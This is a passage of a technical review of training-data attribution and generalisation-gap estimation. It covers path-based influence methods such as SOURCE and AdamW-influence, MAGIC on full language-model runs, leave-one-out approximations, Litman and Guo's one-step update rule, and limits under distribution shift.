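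Wang and colleagues conclude that the classical formula is inadequate because weights and Hessians change during real training. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because its assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves the same limit for suitably convergent runs whose weights do change.

### Tests of SOURCE and data value embeddings

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the results of retraining on random subsets. They used 100 random halves of the training set and retrained at least five times on each. Yang and colleagues tested Integrated Influence with the same kind of correlation.

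With a single trained model, SOURCE beat TracIn, ordinary influence functions and the other methods tested on every task. With each method's scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE still came first except on CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest for models that had stopped after three epochs and for models trained on one dataset and then another, since ordinary influence functions can't separate two stages of training. This is good evidence that the path contains useful information, but the test removes half of the data at once, so it doesn't measure how accurately SOURCE estimates the effect of a single example.

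Wang and colleagues tested single examples by training a small network on a tenth of MNIST with plain stochastic gradient descent, then retraining it with each of 100 random examples removed, one at a time. Data value embeddings ranked the effects well, whether the example was missing from only the last epoch or from all epochs. The classical scores correlated only very weakly with the effects in both cases.

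### Three sources of error

Most developers now train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, rather than plain stochastic gradient descent. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that much of the error in path-based estimates comes from assuming plain stochastic gradient descent when the model was trained with AdamW. They distinguish errors from describing the training procedure wrongly, errors from approximations in the estimate, and errors from hardware, such as rounding and variation in the order in which graphics processors perform operations. Hardware errors also affect retraining, and they were small.

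AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_k=\beta_1m_{k-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,G_k,\qquad q_k=\beta_2q_{k-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,G_k^2,$$

where $G_k$ is the batch gradient. After correcting both averages for starting at zero, it takes the step

$$w_{k+1}=(1-\eta_k\alpha)\,w_k-\eta_k\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat q_k}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight decay and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Removing an example therefore has an effect that isn't proportional to its gradient. It also lingers in the two averages, so later steps would differ even if the loss had no curvature.

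On the first step of a run with one example per batch, the ratio of the two averages is just the sign of the gradient, so each parameter moves by about $\eta_k$ however large the gradient is. Halving the example's weight therefore leaves the step almost unchanged, while removing the example cancels it. The SGD formula would instead predict a change proportional to the gradient.

Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, makes the small change in the gradient itself and tracks its effect on the parameters and both averages together. The derivative $v_k$ becomes a vector three times as long, and a larger matrix replaces $I-\eta_kH_k$ at each step. This takes about three times as much computation and memory as the SGD version. The method also can't use random projections, because they would mix the parameters' separate scales, so Deng and colleagues compute the larger models' scores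 on random subsets of the parameters and average the results.

They then retrained with one example missing from one step, for 200 examples with the MNIST models and 50 with the language models. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss, averaged over held-out examples:

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 1e-3 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
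| | 1e-4 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 1e-5 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1e-3 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 1e-4 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 1e-5 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 1e-4 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5e-5 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 1e-5 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6e-6 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2e-6 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5e-7 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The correction helps in every row, but the learning rate matters at least as much. The highest correlations for the MNIST models come from runs in which the models hardly changed. These runs all lasted fewer than a hundred steps, and at a learning rate of 1e-5, AdamW moves a parameter by at most about 0.00001 per step, or less than 0.001 in total. A network that starts from random weights has barely begun to learn after such small changes, and its generalisation gap is presumably close to zero. At 1e-3, a much more common setting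 for such a network, the correlation is only 0.205.

The GPT-2 results are more encouraging, since a learning rate of 1e-4 is realistic for further training of a model that already works. The Llama runs are harder to interpret because their learning rate never reached the values in the table. It was set to rise gradually over the first 100 steps, but the runs had only 64.

### Why the error grows with step size and remaining path

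Wang and colleagues' analysis of the plain gradient formula shows where the first-order error comes from. Let $d_k$ be the true difference between the parameters of the two runs. Then

$$d_{k+1}=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,d_k+\eta_k(H_k-\tilde H_k)\,d_k,$$

where $\tilde H_k$ is the average Hessian between the two sets of weights. The estimate keeps the first term and drops the second. The two Hessians differ roughly in proportion to $d_k$, so the dropped term grows with the square of the difference between the runs.

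A larger learning rate at step $s$ makes the initial difference larger, and a larger rate afterwards makes each new error larger. If later training neither shrinks nor amplifies the difference, the relative error grows roughly with the square of the learning rate times the number of remaining steps. When example $j$ appears in the last step, the formula gives the exact change in the parameters because there are no later steps to propagate it through. Positive curvature along the rest of the path helps because it shrinks old errors along with the difference, while negative curvature amplifies both.

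Deng and colleagues found that, within a batch, AdamW-influence ranked the examples almost perfectly for batches near the end of training at all three learning rates, and less well for earlier ones. After the optimiser correction, nearly all of the remaining error on the small MNIST network came from mispredicting the final weights, and little came from linearising the held-out loss.

Deng and colleagues attribute the error in the weights to the first-order approximation. However, AdamW-influence also replaces the Hessian with outer products of gradients, and their breakdown doesn't separate the errors from these two approximations. Both errors would accumulate over a longer path.

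They also derive a formula that predicts the size of the estimate's error for each example without retraining, by adding up the dropped second-order terms along the recorded path. On the MNIST models, the rank correlation between predicted and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89 across 4,992 examples. One could use the formula to tell which estimates to trust, even in a run where many are poor.

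The same trade-off appeared when the scores were used to choose training data during a run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's later effect but also adds more error. On MNIST, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 1e-2, 10 steps at 1e-3 and 25 steps at 1e-4.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that doesn't grow with the number of steps $T$. This doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because they assume a learning rate of $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$. These rates add up to at most $2C$ however long the run is, so a longer run takes smaller steps and covers no more training time. The effect of removing one example from one step also shrinks as $T$ grows, while the bound stays constant, so for long enough runs the bound permits an error larger than the effect.

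### Short windows and full runs

The experiments so far used short runs or approximate Hessians. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC's exact derivative to complete training runs of language models. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included worked examples, isolated facts, verbal explanations and code. They measured the loss on problems with addition followed by multiplication, an order of operations the models had never seen in training.

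The full-run calculation failed on the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step going backward through 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Over all those steps, this growth multiplies the derivative by more than $10^{50}$, while the largest number in single precision is about $3\times10^{38}$.

More precise arithmetic probably wouldn't fix the scores. A derivative large enough to overflow implies that a tiny change early in training would alter the final loss enormously. But the difference between two runs soon levels off, as in the two-minimum example, so the derivative at full weight has little to do with the true effect. MAGIC also uses the true Hessian, including its negative curvature, which may be why it overflowed where the approximate methods would have produced a number of ordinary size.

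Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a limit on the size of the derivative. This made all the scores finite, but the linear datamodeling scores were 0.217 and 0.168 for two random seeds. Each was calculated from 12 retrained subsets and is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The test is too small to exclude a moderate correlation, but these results are no reason to rely on the scores. With stronger damping in the optimiser, the model failed to learn arithmetic at all.

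Short windows worked much better. For the larger model, they started from four saved checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps on new data and computed the derivative through those steps only. They then retrained from each checkpoint 48 times, removing a random 1% of the text blocks each time:

| Stage at the start of the window | Problems solved, out of 200 | Median score against retraining |
|---|---|---|
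| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 |

The lowest score came just as the model began to solve the problems. This fits the idea that a derivative is least reliable when training passes through a transition, although all four windows come from one run. A simple product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows where it was tested, so the path matters even over 100 steps.

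No single window length gives reliable estimates for all models. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, scores were between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Scores were also lower with smaller batches, but in these experiments smaller batches usually meant more steps, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The scores of individual text blocks also didn't carry over to other runs. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping but kept the same blocks, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the random seed gave similar correlations. But the same types of data, worked examples and isolated facts, were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

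A low correlation between runs means that a block's score describes one use of the block in one run, not a stable property of the text. Each set of scores can still be correct for its own run. The generalisation gap depends only on an average over examples, which can be stable even when the ranking isn't, but these experiments don't measure that average for self-influence.

### When removal changes later data

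The product formula assumes that later batches stay the same, which may not hold in online reinforcement learning. Rege shows that the derivative of the total effect has two parts. One is the average effect of replaying the learner on data it might have collected anyway. The other comes from changes in the probability of each possible continuation.

Replays alone can't reveal the second part, because they contain no information about how the environment responds to a changed learner. If the learner affects later data only through its own actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known, one can recover the second part by reweighting the recorded data by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to act as recorded. The second part also becomes small at low learning rates, as long as the learner keeps every action reasonably probable. The difference from replay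 then shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

*RL-IF* adds a term to the product formula for how a changed learner alters the data it collects. On two simulated walking tasks, the linear datamodeling scores were 0.192 and 0.218 with the term, and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. TracIn scored 0.055 and 0.138. The test covered only two consecutive rounds of data collection, so a changed learner had little opportunity to alter its data. Most of the effect remained unexplained with or without the term. The result supports leaving out the term over short horizons but provides little evidence about longer runs.

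### What the tests imply for self-influence

Nearly all of these tests measure the effect of a training example on the loss at other examples. But the generalisation gap depends on the loss at the removed example itself, where the estimates could be more or less reliable.

Self-influence should be easier to estimate than influence on other examples. Effects on other examples are often tiny and can have either sign, so small errors disrupt their ranking. An example's effect on itself is usually larger, and leaving it out usually raises its own loss. Timing may also help. In the running example, the 6 has the greatest self-influence when it comes last, which is also when the remaining training path is shortest. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that influence on held-out loss rose gradually towards the end of a language model's training. But they also found very high influence in a brief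 period at the start, when the remaining path is longest and the estimates are likely to be worst.

Wang and colleagues' one example of self-influence shows the effect of timing. They trained GPT-2 for three epochs and estimated which training texts most affected the loss on a passage from the training set about a military video game. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked above the passage itself, but after the second and third epochs the passage ranked first. Wang and colleagues explain that the passage had appeared during a period of low influence. That seems plausible, but they didn't retrain the model without the passage to check.

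There are also reasons why path-based estimates may be less accurate for the gap. If every estimate is ten times too small, the rank correlation doesn't change, but the estimated gap is ten times too small as well. When training uses an example many times, its displacement has to be estimated by a sum over epochs, which left out 14% of the displacement in the two-pass example. Linearising the loss is also riskier for self-influence. It made little difference to the held-out losses that Deng and colleagues measured, but removing an example tends to move its own prediction more than others. With the 6 in last place, the formula predicts its displacement exactly but gives only two-thirds of the rise in its loss. Computing the loss at the displaced prediction, instead of multiplying by the slope, avoids this error.

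Deng and colleagues retrained a model for each removed example and evaluated it on held-out data. Evaluating each model on the example left out of its training would take little more work, and would directly test whether the estimates have the right size as well as the right order.

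## Estimating and reducing the gap from training data alone

Subtracting the training loss from the leave-one-out error gives an estimate of the gap without a test set, but computing the leave-one-out error directly takes $n$ training runs. Most alternatives compute it from a single trained model. Litman and Guo instead apply leave-one-out to a single training step and use the result to change the step.

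### Leave-one-out error from one trained model

In linear regression, the deleted residual $r_i/(1-h_i)$ gives the exact leave-one-out error after one fit. Approximate leave-one-out methods, such as Rad and Maleki's (2020), extend this to other smooth losses. They start from the trained minimum and take one Newton step on the loss without example $i$. For a model that is linear in its features, the estimated prediction at $x_i$ after deletion is

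$$u_i+\frac{\ell_i'\,h_i}{1-\ell_i''\,h_i},\qquad h_i=\frac1n x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ are the derivatives of the example's loss with respect to its prediction $u_i$. All $n$ estimates use the same inverse Hessian. The denominator accounts for the curvature that disappears with the example, which the classical influence function ignores. For squared error the formula is exact, and for logistic regression it is an approximation.

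Generalised cross-validation simplifies this further by replacing every leverage with the average leverage $\bar h$, so the estimated risk is the training loss divided by $(1-\bar h)^2$. In the running example, with labels 1, 2 and 6, all the leverages are $1/3$, so the estimate, $2.33/(2/3)^2=5.25$, exactly equals the leave-one-out error.

These formulas break down for a model that fits every label, because the residual and $1-h_i$ are both zero. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) deals with this case for networks whose tangent kernel $K$ stays fixed. If we add a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ and start from zero predictions, the residual is $\lambda[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y]_i$ and $1-h_i$ is $\lambda[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}$. The factor $\lambda$ cancels, so we can let it go to zero:

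$$\text{deleted residual}=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

In the earlier two-parameter model, one example has features (1, 0) and label 1, and the other has features (1, 1) and label 2. For this model, $K^{-1}y=(0,1)$ and the diagonal of $K^{-1}$ is $(2,1)$. The deleted residuals are therefore 0 and 1, which match retraining from zero. The classical formula and the reweighting derivative both gave zero for the second example.

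*Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* also derives a formula for leave-one-out accuracy with several classes. In its experiments, the leave-one-out error tracked generalisation when networks fitted random labels and when they transferred from one task to another. It also reproduced double descent, in which the test error peaks when a model has just enough capacity to fit the data and then falls again. These results depend on a fixed kernel. In a network that learns features, deleting an example also changes the kernel, so the formula is no longer exact.

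*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) estimates how far deleting a training example would move the prediction for it, and does so for ordinary networks while they are still training. It multiplies the example's prediction error by the variance of the prediction. Optimisers such as RMSprop already maintain most of what this requires, so the estimates take little extra computation. In linear regression with unit noise, the product is the first-order estimate $h_ir_i$. For the 6 in the running example, this gives 1, while the true movement is 1.5. The estimated movements correlated well with those from actual deletions. A small fraction of examples accounted for most of the large effects, and many of these examples looked mislabelled or ambiguous.

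### Early stopping breaks the shortcut

*Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) studies least squares when training stops before the minimum and the number of features $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. Cross-validation with five or ten folds can be badly biased in this setting, because holding out a fifth or a tenth of the data appreciably changes the fitted model.

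Generalised cross-validation provably fails to converge to the population risk at almost every stopping time, even when the features are independent Gaussians and the labels are a linear function of them plus noise. It is known to work for ridge regression in similar settings, because the deleted-residual formula is exact for ridge regression. The formula's derivation fails for a run that stops early.

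The error of generalised cross-validation can be very large when $p$ exceeds $n$. Suppose that training has fitted all but a fraction $f$ of the directions in the labels. The training error is then proportional to $f$ and $(1-\bar h)^2$ equals $f^2$, so their ratio, which is the estimate, grows like $1/f$ although the true risk stays finite. In an experiment with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, generalised cross-validation deviated greatly from the true risk, but exact leave-one-out stayed accurate along the whole path.

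Patil and colleagues prove that this accuracy holds generally for least squares. Under mild conditions on the features and noise, the leave-one-out error converges to the population risk at all stopping times at once, even if the true relationship is not linear. Choosing the stopping time by leave-one-out therefore works as well, in the limit, as choosing it using the true risk. The individual leave-one-out errors also recover the whole distribution of prediction errors, which gives valid prediction intervals.

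Their theorem concerns the risk of the model trained on one particular dataset. The identity for the expected gap gives only an average over datasets and doesn't control the variance, which the theorem does for large least-squares problems. They also compute the errors exactly with less computation than $n$ separate runs, but their method is specific to least squares. Luo and colleagues (2023) approximate leave-one-out for other iterative algorithms, which saves computation when $p$ is much smaller than $n$, but large neural networks meet neither this condition nor the least-squares one.

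### Leaving one example out of one step

Litman and Guo take a batch of $b$ examples and test each one against a step computed from the other $b-1$. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on example $a$, and let $\bar g_{-a}$ be the mean gradient of the others. To first order, the step lowers the loss on $a$ by

$$\ell_a(w)-\ell_a(w-\eta\,\bar g_{-a})\approx\eta\,g_a^\top\bar g_{-a}.$$

Averaging over the batch leaves only products of gradients from different examples:

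$$\frac{\eta}{b(b-1)}\sum_{a\neq c}g_a^\top g_c=\eta\sum_k\left(\bar g_k^2-\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}\right).$$

Here $\bar g_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the gradient for parameter $k$ over the batch. The equality holds because the products over all pairs add up to $b^2\bar g_k^2$, and the pairs that match an example with itself contribute $b(\bar g_k^2+\sigma_k^2)$ of that total.

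A step on the whole batch lowers its average loss by $\eta\sum_k\bar g_k^2$. This exceeds the average fall in each example's loss when the step leaves that example out by $\eta\sum_k\sigma_k^2/(b-1)$. The difference comes from each example's effect on its own loss and, if the batch is fresh, is an unbiased first-order estimate of the generalisation gap that the step creates. Deleting an example and replacing it give the same expected first-order gap, because the expected first-order fall in population risk doesn't depend on the batch size.

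The transfer operator gives the same result. The propagator is the identity over one short step, so the operator reduces to the learning rate times the tangent kernel between the held-out example and the others.

Litman and Guo then choose which parameters to update. Each parameter contributes its own term to the sum, so the total is largest if we keep only the positive terms. Their rule therefore updates parameter $k$ only when

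$$\bar g_k^2>\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}.$$

With a batch of two, this means updating only when the two gradients have the same sign. If the gradients are 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the estimated improvement is $4-1=3$, which is also their product. If they are 3 and −1, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the estimate is $1-4=-3$. An ordinary step would still move the parameter, since the mean isn't zero, but a step on either example alone would raise the loss on the other.

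The rule considers each parameter separately. Litman and Guo also derive a version that can keep or discard any combination of parameters. The matrix for this version is $\bar g\bar g^\top$ minus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so it can have at most one positive eigenvalue. Its optimum would move the weights in at most one direction per step, which may be one reason to prefer the simpler, per-parameter rule.

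### When skipping an update helps

For a fresh batch, $\bar g_k^2-\sigma_k^2/(b-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mu_k^2$, the square of the population gradient. The estimate can be negative, but because $\mu_k^2$ is never negative, an ordinary step never raises the population risk on average, to first order. Litman and Guo say that updating a parameter that fails the test can force a first-order rise in risk. This can happen for a particular batch, but not on average.

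The estimate is also unbiased only if we choose which parameters to update before seeing the batch, but the rule chooses them afterwards. With normally distributed gradients, skipping updates reduces the expected first-order improvement, since it discards some steps in parameters that carry a weak signal. So the benefit must come from second-order effects or from the reuse of examples.

Amir gives a formula that includes the second-order effect of noise. For squared loss and an update that changes the test predictions linearly, the expected change in population risk is

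$$-\eta D+\tfrac12\eta^2V.$$

$D$ measures how well the average update points towards removing the test error. $V$ is the squared size of the average change in the test predictions plus the variance of that change. Noise therefore always adds to the risk after a single step, but in proportion to $\eta^2$. The best step size is $D/V$ if $D$ is positive; otherwise, no step size reduces the risk.

For a single parameter with a curvature of 1, $D$ is $\mu^2$ and $V$ is $\mu^2+v$, where $v$ is the variance of the batch gradient. The best step size is

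$$\eta=\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+v}.$$

This gate has no cutoff, so a weak signal still produces a small step. Litman and Guo list a gate of this form, which they attribute to earlier work, but their published algorithm uses one that goes to zero at the threshold.

We can see the effect of a cutoff by fitting a single constant $w$ to $n$ labels, using the whole training set as the batch. The gradients have mean $w-\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the sample mean, so the update stops once $w$ is within one standard error of $\bar y$. In the running example the standard error is 1.53, and training from 0 stops at 1.47 instead of 3. If the true mean is 3 and the variance is 7, the population risk is then 4.67 instead of 3.5.

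The outcome is better when there is nothing to learn. The table compares the rule with ordinary training to convergence for many normally distributed labels, with ordinary training having a value of 1 in every column. Excess risk is the population risk minus that of the best possible constant.

| True mean of the labels | Expected gap with the rule | Expected excess risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|
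| Far from the starting point | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| At the starting point | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The rule cuts the excess risk by 85% for a parameter that can only fit noise, and doubles it for a parameter with a strong signal. In the second case it also doesn't reduce the gap, because the constant still moves one for one with the sample mean. The rule should therefore do best when most parameters can fit little besides noise, and worse when the data is clean and training is far from finished.

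### The version that Litman and Guo tested

To AdamW's running averages of each parameter's gradient, $\hat m_k$, and of its square, Litman and Guo add a third, $\hat s_k$, of the squared difference between each new batch gradient and the previous running mean. Let $x_k$ be the amount by which $\hat m_k^2$ exceeds $\alpha\hat s_k$, or zero if it doesn't. The algorithm multiplies AdamW's usual update by

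$$\frac{x_k}{x_k+c\,\hat s_k},$$

where the constant $c$ sets how gradually the update returns above the threshold. (A tiny extra term in the denominator prevents division by zero.) They set $\alpha=1$ for fresh batches and $\alpha=b/(n-b)$ for batches from a fixed training set. The smaller value converts the variance of a batch mean into the variance appropriate to all $n$ examples.

This differs from the theorem's rule because it compares a mean over many batches with the variance of a single batch. Under the theorem's rule, a parameter whose gradients are pure noise would pass the threshold on about 32% of fresh, reasonably large batches. Under the algorithm's rule, with AdamW's usual averaging constant of 0.9 and $\alpha=1$, it would pass on fewer than one step in 100,000. With batches of 100 from a training set of 10,000, $\alpha$ is about 0.01 and the same parameter would pass about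 two-thirds of the time. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how strict the algorithm is in practice.

### The experiments and their baselines

Litman and Guo tested the algorithm on tasks where ordinary training fits noise or memorises before it generalises:

| Task | Measure | AdamW | One-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
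| Differential equation with noisy data | Iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| Preference tuning with 30% of labels swapped | Final accuracy | 0.566 | 0.641 |
| Same preference tuning | Average drift from the original model | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Modular division is a standard test of grokking, in which a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. A two-layer transformer trained on a quarter of the problems reached 95% accuracy 4.9 times sooner with the rule than without it. Both runs used the same optimiser settings, but the length of the delay depends strongly on weight decay and learning rate, so tuning AdamW might reduce the difference.

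The differential-equation task has a better baseline. A network of about 1.8 million parameters learned to solve an equation for a wave moving at constant speed, from noisy measurements of the initial wave. Litman and Guo tried AdamW at four learning rates, with three seeds each, and the 3,300 iterations are from the best of them. The rule was 2.4 times faster and reached a lower error, 0.249 against 0.309. Without a warm-up phase, however, the rule took 2,500 iterations, which is only 1.3 times faster than AdamW, and its best error was 0.298. They report no comparison of AdamW with and without warm-up, so the warm-up may account for much of the advantage.

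For preference tuning, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, to favour the better of two answers. They swapped the better and worse answers in 30% of the training pairs and measured accuracy on clean pairs, where guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over three seeds, the rule did better than AdamW on every measure they reported. But the rule also shrinks updates, which by itself would keep the model closer to its starting point and make it fit the swapped labels more slowly. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether AdamW with a lower rate would have done as well.

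Two other experiments give some evidence against that explanation. When a network learned to predict a chaotic system from noisy measurements, AdamW's error on clean data fell and then rose as the network fitted the noise. The rule's final error was lower than AdamW's lowest error during the run, so stopping AdamW early would not have matched it. In an image-denoising task, AdamW's reconstruction also improved and then got worse, while the rule's kept improving.

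These experiments all test the one-step rule, not the identity for the full training path. Litman and Guo do not compare an average displacement, or the rise in loss it causes, with a measured generalisation gap in either the main text or the appendices. The one-step rule needs only the gradients at the current weights, so it could work well even if the full-path estimates were useless.

### Reused examples

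The one-step theorem requires a batch that is independent of everything earlier in training. This holds during the first pass through the data. On later passes, leaving an example out of the current step doesn't make it fresh, because the weights already depend on it.

The running example shows how far off the estimate can be. At convergence the constant is 3, and the gradients for the labels 1, 2 and 6 are 2, 1 and −3. Their mean is zero, and the rule's estimate of the squared population gradient is −2.33. The true value is the squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean, which averages $+2.33$ for labels with a variance of 7. The rule would be unbiased on a fresh batch, but training has already moved the constant to the point where these three gradients cancel, so they give no indication of the remaining error.

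Litman and Guo acknowledge the problem and bound the resulting error by $2M$ times the total variation distance between the distribution of the reused batch and that of a fresh one, where $M$ limits the size of the quantity they are estimating. If the data is continuous and the batch consists of examples the model has already seen, the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound becomes $2M$, which holds for any two distributions and so gives no information.

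The modular-division experiment falls well outside the theorem's conditions. A quarter of the $97\times96=9{,}312$ problems is 2,328 examples. Even with batches of two, the smallest size for which the rule makes sense, 5,950 steps would use each of these examples about five times.

The rule may still help with reused data, for a different reason. In a parameter that can only fit noise, fresh batches push in random directions and the pushes largely cancel. The mean gradient of a fixed training set differs slightly from zero by chance, and it pushes in the same direction on every pass until the model has fitted the set. Litman and Guo show that movement from batch noise grows with the square root of training time, while movement from the training set's mean gradient can grow in proportion to training time, though with a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Their proof assumes a form of stability, namely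 that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients very little.

For a fixed training set, the threshold with $\alpha=b/(n-b)$ corresponds to one standard error of the mean gradient, so the rule tends to suppress persistent gradients that could be due to chance. This seems a more plausible explanation for the results on noisy data than the theorem for fresh batches, but it doesn't make the rule's estimate of population risk unbiased.

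### A different test distribution

The identity for the expected gap exchanges a training example with a test example, so both must come from the same distribution. If the test examples come from another distribution $\mathcal Q$, there is an additional term:

$$\mathbb E[L_{\mathcal Q}-L_S]=\mathbb E[L_{\mathcal D}-L_S]+\mathbb E[L_{\mathcal Q}-L_{\mathcal D}].$$

Leave-one-out can estimate the first term on the right, but we can't estimate the second from training examples drawn from $\mathcal D$ unless we know how the distributions are related. Suppose the training labels in the running example come from a distribution with mean 3 and variance 7, and the test labels have the same variance but mean 5. This shift in the mean raises the expected difference between test and training loss from 2.33 to 4.33 but doesn't change any leave-one-out estimate.

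Amir proves a general version of this limitation. If a linear model with two parameters is trained from zero on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, its two weights grow together towards 1. The test set could be either the single point (1, 1) or the single point (−1, −1), with positive as the correct class in both cases. The training run would be the same for either test set, but the model would classify (1, 1) correctly as soon as training begins and never classify (−1, −1) correctly.

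So no function of the training loss, the size of the weights, the training gradients or the spectrum of the tangent kernel can determine, for every possible test distribution, whether or when a model will generalise. Amir points out that measuring the training run more accurately would not help, because even complete knowledge of it would not determine the answer. Any prediction from training data needs an assumption that connects the training examples to the test examples.

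The identity makes such an assumption, so it doesn't conflict with this result. It also describes an average over training sets, whereas Amir fixes one training set and varies the test distribution. This difference matters even when training and test examples come from the same distribution. Suppose that 1% of examples are of a rare kind, and that a model gets them wrong unless it has trained on one. About 98% of training sets with two examples contain no rare ones. Their training runs look exactly as they would if the rare kind didn't exist, so leave-one-out finds no errors of this type. In nearly all of the other 2%, one of the two examples is rare, the model trained without it gets it wrong, and the leave-one-out error is 50%. The average over training sets is about 1%, which is correct, but almost every individual estimate is wrong.
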